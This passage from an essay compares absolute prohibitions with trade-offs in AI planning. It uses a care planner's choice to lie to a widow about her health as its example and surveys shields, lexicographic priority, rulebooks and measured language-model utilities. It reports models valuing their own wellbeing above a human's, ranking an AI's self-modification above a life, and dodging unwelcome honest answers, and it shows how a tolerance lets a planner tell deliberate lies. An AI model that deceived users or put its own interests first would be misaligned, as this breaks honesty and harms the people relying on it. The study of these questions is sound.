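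In another part of the *Summa*, Aquinas did allow that a person can trap himself. Someone who acts out of vanity does wrong whether he does his duty for that motive or neglects it, but he can escape by giving up the motive. If a planner's cost model wrongly labels both speaking and silence as lies, the planner has no such way out, and somebody has to correct the model.

Morality also requires more than refraining. An essay in Public Discourse defends the core prohibition on damaging basic goods but adds that a person who always does nothing isn't open to those goods. A planner that met every limit by producing no output would leave the widow without visits or treatment.

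### The reason behind a limit

Ronald Dworkin once suggested that judges in hard cases should discard any interpretation that doesn't fit past law adequately, then choose the morally soundest of the rest. This looks much like constrained optimization. Finnis compared Dworkin's method to looking for the funniest novel among those that are short enough. He objected that Dworkin gave no criterion for "adequately," and that any criterion would itself have to be judged by fit and soundness, leading to an infinite regress.

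The agency's 2% is open to the same objection, since nothing about honesty explains why 2% would be acceptable and 3% would not. But the natural law theorist has an argument for zero. Finnis argues that a basic good always gives people a reason not to damage it. Deceiving the widow damages her knowledge, so the planner's owners would need a better reason to justify it. If the goods have no common measure, no reason can count as better, and only a feeling could lead the owners to go ahead.

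The argument needs more than incommensurability. If health and knowledge have no common measure, the reason to protect her health isn't worse than the reason not to deceive her, so both options would seem to be open, as they are with A and B. Finnis avoids this by adding that people must respect a reason against deliberately damaging a good unless a better reason defeats it. This puts the burden of proof on the case for damaging the good, and the lack of a common measure doesn't explain why it belongs there. Mather, who accepts that goods are often incommensurable, concludes that this is consistent with absolute duties but doesn't require them. Shea and others who think people can sometimes compare goods without a common unit would also say that one reason is sometimes better than another.

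The reason for a norm, even a disputed one, shows where the norm stops applying, which a number can't do. Grisez points out that "don't swallow barium sulfate" is a good dietary rule, but not for someone who needs a stomach X-ray. Similarly, it is wrong to drink oneself into a stupor, but not for a patient who needs a leg amputated and has no other anesthetic. In Grisez's view, this is because the reason for the norm, to stop people from drinking to escape their problems, doesn't apply to the patient, not because the patient has weighed drunkenness against health and found it the lesser evil.

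Suppose the widow asks the planner to play a card game that involves bluffing. Anyone who knows why lying is wrong can see that a bluff in a game she has agreed to play is not a lie. A cost model may score the bluff correctly if its training examples included games, but the planner receives only the score, not the reason for it. This limitation comes from the formalism, which contains costs and budgets but no reasons for them. The people who define the cost can still use reasons, and they can revise it when they find a case like this.

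### Should a prohibition ever give way?

Many moral philosophers think no prohibition is absolute. Catholic theologians have argued about this for decades, and Lawler, Boyle and May, in *Making Good Moral Choices*, call the two sides proportionalism and "the morality of principles." Steffen uses natural law but holds that moral absolutes don't always fit complex situations, though his reviewer in Public Discourse thinks he replaces them with vague intuition.

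Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a problem about risk in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. Suppose this is permissible if he means to kill them, and absolutely forbidden if he is innocent. Nobody can be certain whether he is innocent. If any chance of innocence forbids shooting, the prohibition determines almost every decision. The absolutist might instead allow shooting when the chance of guilt is at least 95%. But suppose two skiers on separate slopes each threaten a different group, and each is 96% likely to be guilty. Shooting either one is permissible, but the chance that both are guilty is only about 92%, so shooting both is forbidden.

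Aquinas would avoid this case, because he doesn't let private people intend to kill even a guilty attacker. His standard of due care can also deal with many unintended risks. But the problem remains whenever a prohibition depends on a fact that the agent doesn't know. A planner's beliefs are often probabilities, and it isn't clear how unlikely a statement must be before making it counts as a lie. The planner can at least solve this easily by telling the widow how sure it is.

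Extreme cases are harder. Suppose a man who has threatened to kill the widow phones to ask whether she is at home, and would take silence as a yes. Most people would want the planner to lie. Augustine admitted that such high-stakes cases troubled him greatly, but he did not change his answer. Nozick left open whether side constraints may be violated to prevent what he called "catastrophic moral horror."

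The critics have the better case here. One lie to a would-be murderer seems plainly less bad than the widow's death, and people can judge this without a unit for measuring truth against life. The natural law theorist can reply that an exception needs a boundary, and that drawing one raises the same question as Dworkin's "adequately." But there can be clear cases on either side of an unclear boundary.

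Grisez advises people in difficult cases to look for an option nobody has considered. The agency could program the planner never to tell any caller where the widow is. Callers would then learn nothing from its silence, and it wouldn't need to lie.

Engineers may also have a reason for absolute limits that has little to do with natural law. A planner that lies in emergencies will lie to anyone who can convince it there is an emergency. Anthropic warns that people sometimes invent a good purpose to get a model to do something harmful, and its hard constraints stay the same whatever a user tells the model. Unlike Finnis's argument, this one depends on how easily people can fool the machine, so it would weaken if machines got better at checking users' claims.

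## Do forbidden actions and strict priorities come closer to a prohibition?

A constrained planner allowed zero lies ends up honest, but only after learning how much reward each lie would bring and how large a penalty cancels that reward. An engineer who wants something closer to a prohibition can instead remove lying from the planner's options or rank honesty above every other aim.

### Deleting the lie

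The simplest way to remove an action from an agent's options is an action mask, a list that marks each action as allowed or forbidden. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats masks as one kind of shield, a module that checks each action the agent proposes and rejects or changes unsafe ones before they take effect. Suppose the planner proposes to tell the widow that her doctor will count her tablets tonight. The shield checks the doctor's calendar, finds no visit scheduled, and makes the planner choose a different action.

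The shield blocks the lie no matter how much it would have improved her health, because the shield doesn't use the reward. If the shield is on from the start of training, the planner never tells this lie and never learns what reward it would bring. This is closer to Finnis's advice to stop considering an option once one sees that it is always wrong than a multiplier is. The shield also doesn't rank honesty against health, so it is compatible with the claim that basic goods have no common measure.

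But someone has to describe the forbidden act in terms a program can check. Checking a calendar catches the lie about the doctor, but not the misleading true remark about his visit.

A shield may also need to look beyond the next action. Suppose that on Monday the planner schedules a message for Thursday saying that her friend will arrive at three. If the friend cancels and the planner can't recall the message, it will be false when it goes out. The shield therefore has to block the scheduling on Monday. According to *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), a classical shield guarantees that the agent never reaches a bad state and never interferes with an agent that already meets this standard.

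Such a guarantee traditionally requires a complete model of the environment, which nobody has for the widow's life. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, extend a method that needs no such model but looks only one or a few steps ahead. Their version learns to estimate the chance that a whole course of action, such as running a reminder schedule until Thursday, will finish safely. In simulated navigation tasks, this made training considerably safer without hurting performance. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns a range of possible models from experience and blocks any policy that would be unsafe under even one of them. Its guarantee holds with high confidence but not with certainty.

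### How much risk may a shield allow?

*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) states that in a deterministic world, nothing can outweigh a forbidden state. When outcomes depend on chance, blocking every action that might lead to a forbidden state could leave the agent with nothing to do, so engineers often set a risk threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the risk of each action in each state and masks the riskier ones. In one test, where a simulated robot could slip into lava, there were only a few violations with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. Without a shield, the robot learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept committing violations throughout training.

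Small risks add up, however. If a shield allows any statement with at most a 0.1% chance of being false, a planner that makes fifty such statements a week can have about a 93% chance of saying something false within a year. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* warns that a common type of shield, which evaluates each step separately, doesn't guarantee safety. The paper proposes shields that guarantee a limit on the overall chance of reaching a bad state, though they still tolerate some chance of reaching one.

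*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) allows a system to enter a state where its behavior may be unacceptable, if it can correct itself. This is sensible for honest mistakes, since a planner that gave the widow the wrong time can call her back. It would be a poor rule for lies, because the planner could deceive her every day as long as it later told her the truth.

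### A limit on every run

A limit on average cost lets good behavior in some cases offset bad behavior in others. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) instead requires the agent to stay within its budget with probability one. It adds the remaining budget to the state. If the agency allows one lie per client per month, the state records whether the planner has already told the widow one. Exceeding the budget has an infinite cost, so honest conversations with other clients can't offset a second lie to her.

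An infinite cost is impractical in training, so Sootla and colleagues replace it with a finite number, n. They prove that the best achievable results approach those of the infinite version as n grows. In one test, where ordinary costs ranged from 0 to 1, they set n to 200. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high safety costs, but the number rose again at 10,000 and 100,000, probably for numerical reasons.

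In a simple task, swinging up a pendulum, every test run of the new method stayed within the budget, while methods that limit the average produced some runs that exceeded it. In a harder navigation task, a few of the new method's runs exceeded it too. The method also doesn't prevent violations during training. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) applies the same idea to language models as they generate text, without a Lagrange multiplier.

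With a budget of zero, the theory describes an absolute limit. The program that engineers actually run has a very large penalty.

### Ranking honesty first

A planner that gives honesty lexicographic priority over health compares options on health only when they tie on honesty. This ranking violates the continuity axiom, so no single utility can represent it. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that it can be represented by a ranked list of utilities, in which the first utility where two options differ decides between them. According to the restatement in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if such a list represents them.

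For the planner, the first entry could be minus the share of conversations in which it lies, and the second could be the widow's health. In the week with friends, never lying scores (0, 2) and always lying scores (−1, 7), so never lying ranks higher because its first entry is larger. We can add any multiple of the first entry to the second without changing the ranking. Adding 1,000 times the first entry gives (0, 2) and (−1, −993), and subtracting it gives (0, 2) and (−1, 1007). Never lying ranks higher in both cases, so the list sets no exchange rate between honesty and health.

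A strict priority list does contain a ranking, though, and new natural lawyers deny that one basic good ranks above another. They would reject a list that put the widow's knowledge above her health. Under that list, the planner would replace her physiotherapy with lectures if she learned anything from them. A first entry that counts only the planner's own lies is easier for them to accept, because it concerns a kind of act. But Hausner's theorem keeps the completeness axiom, so the rest of the list must still rank treatment above friends, below them or equal to them.

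*Beyond Scalar Rewards* shows that two entries are enough under its "Safety First" axiom. Under this axiom, one outcome is so bad that any gamble with any chance of it is worse than every safe option. The first entry then depends only on the chance of that outcome, and the second ranks options that are equally safe.

The paper extends this to sequences of events by assuming that past events don't change preferences about the future. Under mild conditions, one deterministic policy is then best from every starting point. A constrained planner may have to randomize, and it may lie to the widow more often if it also has many cooperative clients. A planner that ranks honesty first has no reason to do either.

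The two-entry version suits a catastrophe better than a lie, because every history that includes the bad event has the same utility. A planner that had lied in January would therefore have no reason to avoid lying in February or to look after the widow's health. To make every lie matter, the engineer needs the more general version, in which the first entry can add up the lies.

The paper also compares strict priority with penalties and limits. An agent has to reach a target by a short path, but part of the direct route is unsafe. With a penalty on risk, or a limit above zero, the agent may cut through the unsafe area to save distance. It goes around under strict priority or a limit of exactly zero. If every route crossed the unsafe area, a limit of zero would have no solution, but under strict priority the agent would take the route with the least exposure, however long it was.

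### When no option is completely safe

Suppose the planner's calendars are sometimes out of date, so that anything it tells the widow has a one in 1,000 chance of being false. If its first aim is to minimize the chance of saying something false, staying silent ranks above sending any reminder. Her health affects the choice only when two options have exactly the same estimated risk of falsehood, which hardly ever happens. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* accepts that strict priority is appropriate only when aims can't be traded off, a situation that may be less common in practice.

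The planner can avoid much of this problem if its first aim is never to say what it believes is false. A mistake caused by an old calendar wouldn't violate that aim. Like Anthropic's hard constraints, the aim concerns the agent's own acts. An aim about outcomes doesn't avoid the problem in this way. If the first aim were that the widow never falls, the planner would rank any plan that included walking below one that kept her in bed.

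The usual fix is to ignore small differences in the first aim. *gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022) describes thresholded lexicographic ordering, in which each higher aim counts only up to a set level. If that level is a 95% chance of a week without a false statement, the planner can choose the most useful statements, up to 51 a week. Another method gives a higher aim some slack, letting it fall short of its best value by a set amount.

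Either repair brings back a tolerance, and the planner may use it in ways that nobody intended. If the planner needs to make only 30 statements in a week, it has about a 97% chance of making no errors. It could then tell a deliberate lie in one randomly chosen week in fifty and still meet the 95% level.

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 98 versions of the trolley problem and turns a ranking of norms into weights. The designer chooses β, the smallest difference that should count. The lowest norm has a weight of 1. Each higher norm's weight is calculated by adding 1 to the total weight of the norms below it, then dividing the result by β. With two norms and a β of 0.01, the weights are 200 and 1.

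In one scenario, a trolley is about to kill five people. The agent can do nothing, divert the trolley so that it kills three others, or push a bystander in front of it, which kills only the bystander. Diverting the trolley scores highest if the norm against personally harming someone takes priority, but pushing the bystander scores highest if minimizing deaths does.

These weights only approximate strict priority. Suppose the planner's honesty has a weight of 200 and the widow's health, as a fraction of 10, has a weight of 1. Lying about the doctor never raises the total score. But telling her once that her tablet box contains a sensor might work for the next 1,000 conversations. The planner would tell that lie, because it lowers the honesty score by 0.001, which subtracts 0.2 from the total, and raises her health from 2 to 7, which adds 0.5.

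### A penalty large enough to enforce the norm

*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) presents ethical embedding, a method that adds a weighted ethical reward to the agent's own reward and finds the smallest weight above which every optimal policy is ethical. In their example, an agent on its way to work finds garbage blocking the path. It can throw the garbage aside, perhaps hitting someone, or take it to a bin, which is slower. Hitting someone earns an ethical reward of −1, and using the bin earns 1. The table gives the discounted totals.

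| Policy | Own reward | Ethical reward | Ethical weights that make it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage without caring who it hits | 4.67 | −0.5 | Below 5.2 |
| Obeys the rule against hitting people | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Takes the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | Above 7 |

With a weight of 7.1, an ordinary learning algorithm took fewer than 1,500 practice runs to settle on using the bin. A weight just above 5.2 would have been enough to enforce the prohibition. The extra weight makes the agent do the most praiseworthy thing it can, although Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues accept that some good acts are not obligatory.

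*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021), an earlier account of the method, proves that a large enough weight exists for any finite problem in which some policy is ethical. But the weight is right only for the problem the engineer calculated it for. A fixed penalty of 6 stopped lies worth 5 but failed when better tablets made them worth more. A change of units can have the same effect, even though nothing changes for the widow. If the agency scores health out of 100 instead of 10, lying adds 50 and the planner always lies.

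| Design | Lies when lying adds 5 | Lies when lying adds 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | Never | Never |
| Honesty ranked first | Never | Never |
| Budget of 2% | 2% of conversations | 2% of conversations |
| Fixed penalty of 6 | Never | Always |

The 2021 paper recommends calculating the weight for each problem because the scale of the agent's own rewards can strongly affect what it learns. If the engineer repeats the calculation, the penalty rises to just over 50 and the planner is honest again. Like a Lagrange multiplier, the penalty depends on how much the planner would gain by lying. But the calculation covers only the actions and effects in the engineer's model. If the model left out the lie about the sensor, the penalty might be too small to prevent it.

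### Rules that are only partly ranked

Engineers can also rank some rules and leave others unranked. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes this approach, developed for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it, and a rulebook ranks some or all of the rules. Outcome A is at least as good as outcome B if, for every rule that A violates more than B does, B violates a higher-ranked rule more than A does.

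In one example, an obstacle blocks the road. The car can stop, pass close to the obstacle within its lane, or cross the lane line by a shorter or longer path to leave more room. The top rule is to avoid getting blocked. Below it are two rules with no ranking between them, to stay in the lane and to keep clear of obstacles, and below those is a rule favoring short paths. Stopping violates the top rule, so it ranks last, and the shorter path across the line ranks above the longer one. Passing close is neither better nor worse than crossing the line, but the two are not equal either, because outcomes are equal only if they violate every rule to the same degree. A rulebook can therefore distinguish a preferential gap from a tie, which a weighted sum cannot do.

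A rulebook for the widow could rank honesty first, with health and company below it and unranked against each other. F, which requires a lie, would rank below the other five plans. Among those five, A+ would beat A, and C would beat D. The other eight pairs would be gaps, and no plan would beat A+, B or C.

In nuTonomy's system, however, developers resolve these gaps before the car drives by adding priorities until the rules rank every outcome. The car passes close to the obstacle if staying in the lane comes first, or crosses the line if clearance does. Censi and colleagues would ideally like nationwide regulations, based on public discussion, to settle priorities between conflicting rules. Settling them in advance makes sense for traffic, where there is no time to consult anyone. The widow has time to decide, so her planner's engineer could leave the last two rules unranked and let her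 choose among the three remaining plans.

A rulebook also differs from a prohibition because it never completely rules out an outcome. Censi and colleagues want a car that faces only catastrophic outcomes to pick the least bad one. Likewise, if every option involved a lie, the planner would choose the smallest lie. A rulebook can still distinguish what an agent does from what others do. In another example, a car must hit either an obstacle in its lane or an oncoming vehicle, and it would be at fault only for hitting the vehicle. Censi and colleagues rank the rule against at-fault collisions higher, so the car hits the obstacle.

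### Three moral theories in one car

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, keep the ethics separate from the task. An engineer describes the task with an ordinary reward, then adds a moral principle that every policy must satisfy. They wrote simplified versions of three theories:

- Divine command theory becomes a list of forbidden states. The agent may not take any action with even the slightest chance of reaching one.
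- W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which can conflict, becomes a penalty for neglecting each duty. The expected total must stay within a tolerance.
- Virtue ethics becomes a set of examples. In each state, the agent may do only what a moral exemplar has done in that state.

In the planner, a list of forbidden states rules out lies as a mask does, and lies are just as hard to describe. The duties would count lies and late reminders in one total, so a planner could make up for more lies by always being punctual. If the examples came from an honest carer's records, nobody would have to define a lie, because the planner could say only what she had said. But it would have no permitted action in a situation she had never faced.

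Svegliato and colleagues tested the theories on a simulated car making three trips. They measured the "price of morality", the loss in performance compared with a car that followed no ethical theory.

| Theory | Setting | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | Speeding | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Forbidden states | Speeding, and normal speed among many pedestrians | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
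| Duties | Tolerance of 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Duties | Tolerance of 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Examples | Cautious drivers | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Examples | Cautious drivers, and drivers who avoid highways and busy places | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

The car lost less time as the tolerance rose, because it drove faster on some roads. The longer list of forbidden states slowed the car exactly as much as following cautious drivers did, because both allow the same fastest driving. An observer could not tell from the car's driving which of the two theories its engineers had chosen.

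This "price" measures what the agent gave up to satisfy the principle. It is also different from an exchange rate, because an absolute prohibition can have a high "price" even if no one weighed it against the task.

In a small study, seven planning and robotics experts programmed the same moral requirements both by changing the car's reward and by filling in the duties framework. The requirements were that the car never speed among many pedestrians and that it commit a minor offense, such as speeding among few pedestrians, at most once per trip on average. Using the framework took an average of 24 minutes, and every expert's car met the requirements and drove as efficiently as they allowed. Changing the reward took an average of 45 minutes, and most of the resulting cars broke the requirements or drove too slowly.

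This is good evidence, though from few people, that engineers find it easier to state a limit than to guess the right reward. But the duties framework adds all the penalties together, so it can enforce "never" only indirectly: the engineer has to set the penalty for a serious offense so high that minor offenses are always a better use of the tolerance.

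## How are competing values weighed inside a trained language model?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, contains no list of duties and penalties that an engineer could read. Its developers train it on people's judgments and on several rewards at once, and each step affects how much one value counts against another. Suppose the care agency replaces its planner with a language model, and the widow asks whether she should skip Thursday's physiotherapy to have lunch with a friend. The answer will probably favor either her health or her friend's company, and it may be hard to find out who decided which one it favors.

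### Raters and written principles

Many developers write principles for their models, such as "respect privacy". Raters, who may be people or other models, then decide which of two answers follows the principles better. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call the raters' room for judgment "alignment discretion". *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) explains that they classify a comparison as consensus if all the relevant principles favor the same answer, conflict if at least two favor different answers, and indifference if none is decisive.

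Suppose one answer urges the widow not to miss a session so soon after breaking her hip, and another tells her the lunch is worth one missed session. A principle about protecting health favors the first, and a principle about respecting people's choices favors the second. The rater has to override one principle, and the dataset may store only the winning answer.

Buyl and colleagues studied two public collections of human preference judgments, hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF, and found that raters had excessive discretion. In a large share of the comparisons, principles conflicted or favored neither answer, and raters sometimes disagreed even when there should have been a consensus. They compare raters to judges, who also apply abstract principles to particular cases, but judges usually have to publish their reasons, while raters may only have to click on an answer. Thousands of these clicks may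 produce priorities that nobody would have chosen.

Even detailed principles leave conflicts for the trained model to resolve. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values and gave them to twelve leading models. They found contradictions between developers' stated principles and passages that models interpreted differently. Models violated the specifications 5 to 13 times as often in the scenarios where they disagreed most. Models from different developers also had systematically different priorities, even when their training objectives were similar. Reading a list of principles is therefore not enough to predict how a model will weigh them.

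### Adding up the rewards

Developers train reward models on the raters' judgments. They may also use scores from a rubric, which is a checklist that another model applies, or from automatic checks, such as whether an answer is short enough. Safe RLHF keeps helpfulness and harm separate and limits the harm, but adding the scores together is more common.

One popular training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the program calculates an advantage for each:

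advantage = (the answer's total reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the totals vary. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Two rewards with equal weights in this sum can have very unequal effects. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that the advantage correlates more strongly with the reward that has the larger spread. If the rewards are unrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. In one of their simulations, standard deviations of 1 and 5 give correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98, so a model trained this way would learn almost entirely from the second reward.

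They also trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Another model then judged whether each translation was better than the untrained model's. The table shows the results for a small version of Llama.

| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Wins against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
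| GRPO, rewards added first | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO, each reward normalized first | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

With GRPO, the model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. For one translation, it produced a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. On two other base models, GRPO improved the translations overall, but MO-GRPO improved them more.

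MO-GRPO subtracts each reward's average and divides by its standard deviation before adding the rewards. The units then don't matter, so the agency could score company out of 100 instead of 10 without changing what the planner learns. But the sum still sets an exchange rate between the rewards, which depends on the other answers in the group. Suppose the planner proposes A, B and one other week, and the training program normalizes health and company this way.

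| Third week in the group | One point of health counts as | A against B |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1.00 points of company | Tie |
| F | 1.18 points of company | A scores higher |
| A+ | 0.96 points of company | B scores higher |

A has six more points of health than B and six fewer of company, so A scores higher whenever a point of health counts for more than a point of company. Changing the third week from F to A+ reverses the ranking of A and B, even though it has no bearing on whether treatment is better for the widow than time with friends. These shifts may partly cancel out over many prompts, but the average rate at which health trades against company still depends on what the model tends to propose.

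Setting the weights by hand may not help much either. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also normalize each reward separately and then rescale the combined advantages. They trained a model on mathematics problems with separate rewards for answering correctly and for staying within 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). When they cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers to problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. They argue that the model satisfies the length limit first, almost regardless of its weight, because length is much easier to learn than mathematics.

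Rewarding short answers only when they were also correct worked better. Accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weights also had a more predictable effect. This design comes closer to giving correctness priority than to trading it against brevity at a set rate, and it controlled the model better than the set rate did.

### Leaving the weights to the user

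Developers can also let users set the balance after training. In 2023, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed "rewarded soups". They train several copies of one model, each on a different reward, and then average the copies' parameters, the numbers inside a model that determine what it writes:

θ = w × θ_health + (1 − w) × θ_company

Here θ_health and θ_company are the parameters of the two copies, and the user chooses w to get a blended model without further training. Blending usually works because copies with the same starting point remain similar enough to average.

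Another approach gives the model the weights as an input, as in the network that worked like a slider for the widow. Conditional language policies, introduced in 2024, combine this approach with blending by training the parts of the blend together under many different weights.

A slider for a language model can change the outcome more smoothly than the widow's earlier slider, which jumped from B to A+. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the effect of a small change in the weights. Suppose the starting model books A and B equally often, and the widow sets the weight on health to 0.55. A's total is then 0.6 higher than B's. If the strength of the penalty, β, is 1, the best policy books A in 65% of weeks. If β is 0.1, it books A in more than 99% of weeks. The slider shows 0.55 in both cases, because the developer has chosen β.

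The user therefore controls the relative emphasis on rewards that other people have defined. She doesn't control what the raters counted as good company or how sharply the model responds to her setting, and she can't use the slider to say that she is torn.

The easiest way to set priorities is to write them in the instructions. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models their own rankings of 16 values and checking whether their choices in moral dilemmas then followed those rankings more closely. Results were inconsistent, and Claude models followed their rankings less closely than before. Each ranking came from the model itself, so this isn't a direct test of obedience to users. Earlier work cited in the paper found an improvement of about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six, which suggests that shorter lists may work better.

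### Measuring a model's exchange rates

Researchers have also tried to measure the priorities of models after training. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question ten times and asked it in both orders, then fitted a utility to every outcome:

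P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here μ is an outcome's average utility and σ² is its variance, which allows for inconsistent answers. The function Φ turns the result into a probability, so equal averages give 50%. If the fitted utilities also predict choices the researchers left out of the fit, the model's choices are coherent.

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models were more decisive, and that a single set of utilities predicted their choices better. These models also had fewer cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, cycles occurred in under 1% of cases. The researchers conclude that value systems emerge as models grow.

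To find exchange rates, they asked about different quantities of the same good, such as numbers of lives saved in a given country, and fitted a curve for each good:

U(N) = a ln N + b

GPT-4o assigned roughly the same utility to ten American lives as to one Japanese life, which implies that it would trade the ten for the one. It also assigned higher utility to its own wellbeing than to that of a middle-class American.

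The curve can turn a slight preference into a large rate. If two countries have the same a, the rate between them is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). If their b values differ by 0.23, the rate is about 1.26 lives to one when a is 1, but about ten to one when a is 0.1. A low a means the model hardly responds to the number of lives, so a rate of ten to one may reflect indifference to numbers more than a strong preference for one nationality.

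Decisiveness is also a poor measure of completeness. A model that found every pair of outcomes exactly equal would have complete preferences without being decisive about anything. A model with a preferential gap still has to answer "A" or "B", even though its preferences are incomplete.

Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models sometimes give the same letter even when the order of the options is swapped. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it always took the money at $10,000 and always took the car at $1,000. The researchers interpret the repeated "A" as indifference, and counting such answers as an even split made the utilities fit better. But a gap in the model's ranking, where neither option is better and they aren't equal, would produce the same pattern, because a large enough improvement closes a gap too. Offering $3,100 would be a better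 test, since a small improvement should break a tie but may not close a gap.

### When models may decline to choose

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from eleven countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favored some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose the neutral answer for every pair, so all the countries scored the same. Khan and colleagues conclude that the apparent preferences are largely a product of how researchers ask the question.

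Mazeika and colleagues had already acknowledged that a model may deny favoring any country when asked directly. That neutral answer could be a response learned in training, just as the forced answer could be an artifact of the question. The experiment shows that the ranking depends on the question format, but it does not show which format better predicts what the model will do.

Mahajan and colleagues let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" instead of choosing between values in the abstract. The models gave one of these answers between 48% and 100% of the time. The researchers dropped those answers and ranked the values by the remaining ones. These rankings matched the models' forced choices in concrete dilemmas considerably better than rankings from abstract questions where the models had to choose every time. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to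 about 0.7. So the preferences that models state when they don't have to choose do carry information, and forcing an answer to every question obscures it.

When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many usually did, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. "Equal preference" suggests indifference, whereas "depends" could mean that the model lacks facts or has a gap. The analysis excludes both answers, so it can't distinguish these cases.

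### Retests on newer models

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated the utility experiment with 50 outcomes and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models answered each question on its own and as part of a task, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest (3.68 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6). When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a death for six of seven world regions, but it did so for none of them in the news, Reddit and neutral contexts.

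The widow's permissible weights, from 0.4 to 0.6, give a similar range of exchange rates, with the highest rate 2.25 times the lowest. But her range represents views a reasonable person could adopt, whereas writing an essay instead of a video script is no reason to change how much a life is worth.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests whether models' measured preferences motivate them. The utilities that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted for seven models predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. The outcome came from the top or bottom third of the model's ranking. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. In a separate comparison, work written after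 an instruction to try hard beat work written without it 76.8% of the time, so the models were able to do better.

This is good evidence that a high utility doesn't work as an incentive, but the preferences may still affect behavior. Zhou and Ackerman cite related research in which models' advice about donations and their refusals matched their measured preferences.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose, so each choice had a direct consequence. As in *Utility Engineering*, more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers estimate that models would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. If the widow asked one question about exercises and another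 about whether she would ever walk unaided, a model that could choose might answer only the first, even if nobody had set a rate for trading honesty against comfort.

*Incoherent Values?* uses a test close to the small-improvement argument. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3% of comparisons without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini met it in 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence didn't simply increase with model size.

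The standard is strict because one small dip across seven versions counts as a failure. A forced choice may also make a gap look like incoherence. If the widow has a gap between A and B, she may pick A over B today and B over A+ tomorrow, which Ajayi and colleagues would treat as circular preferences.

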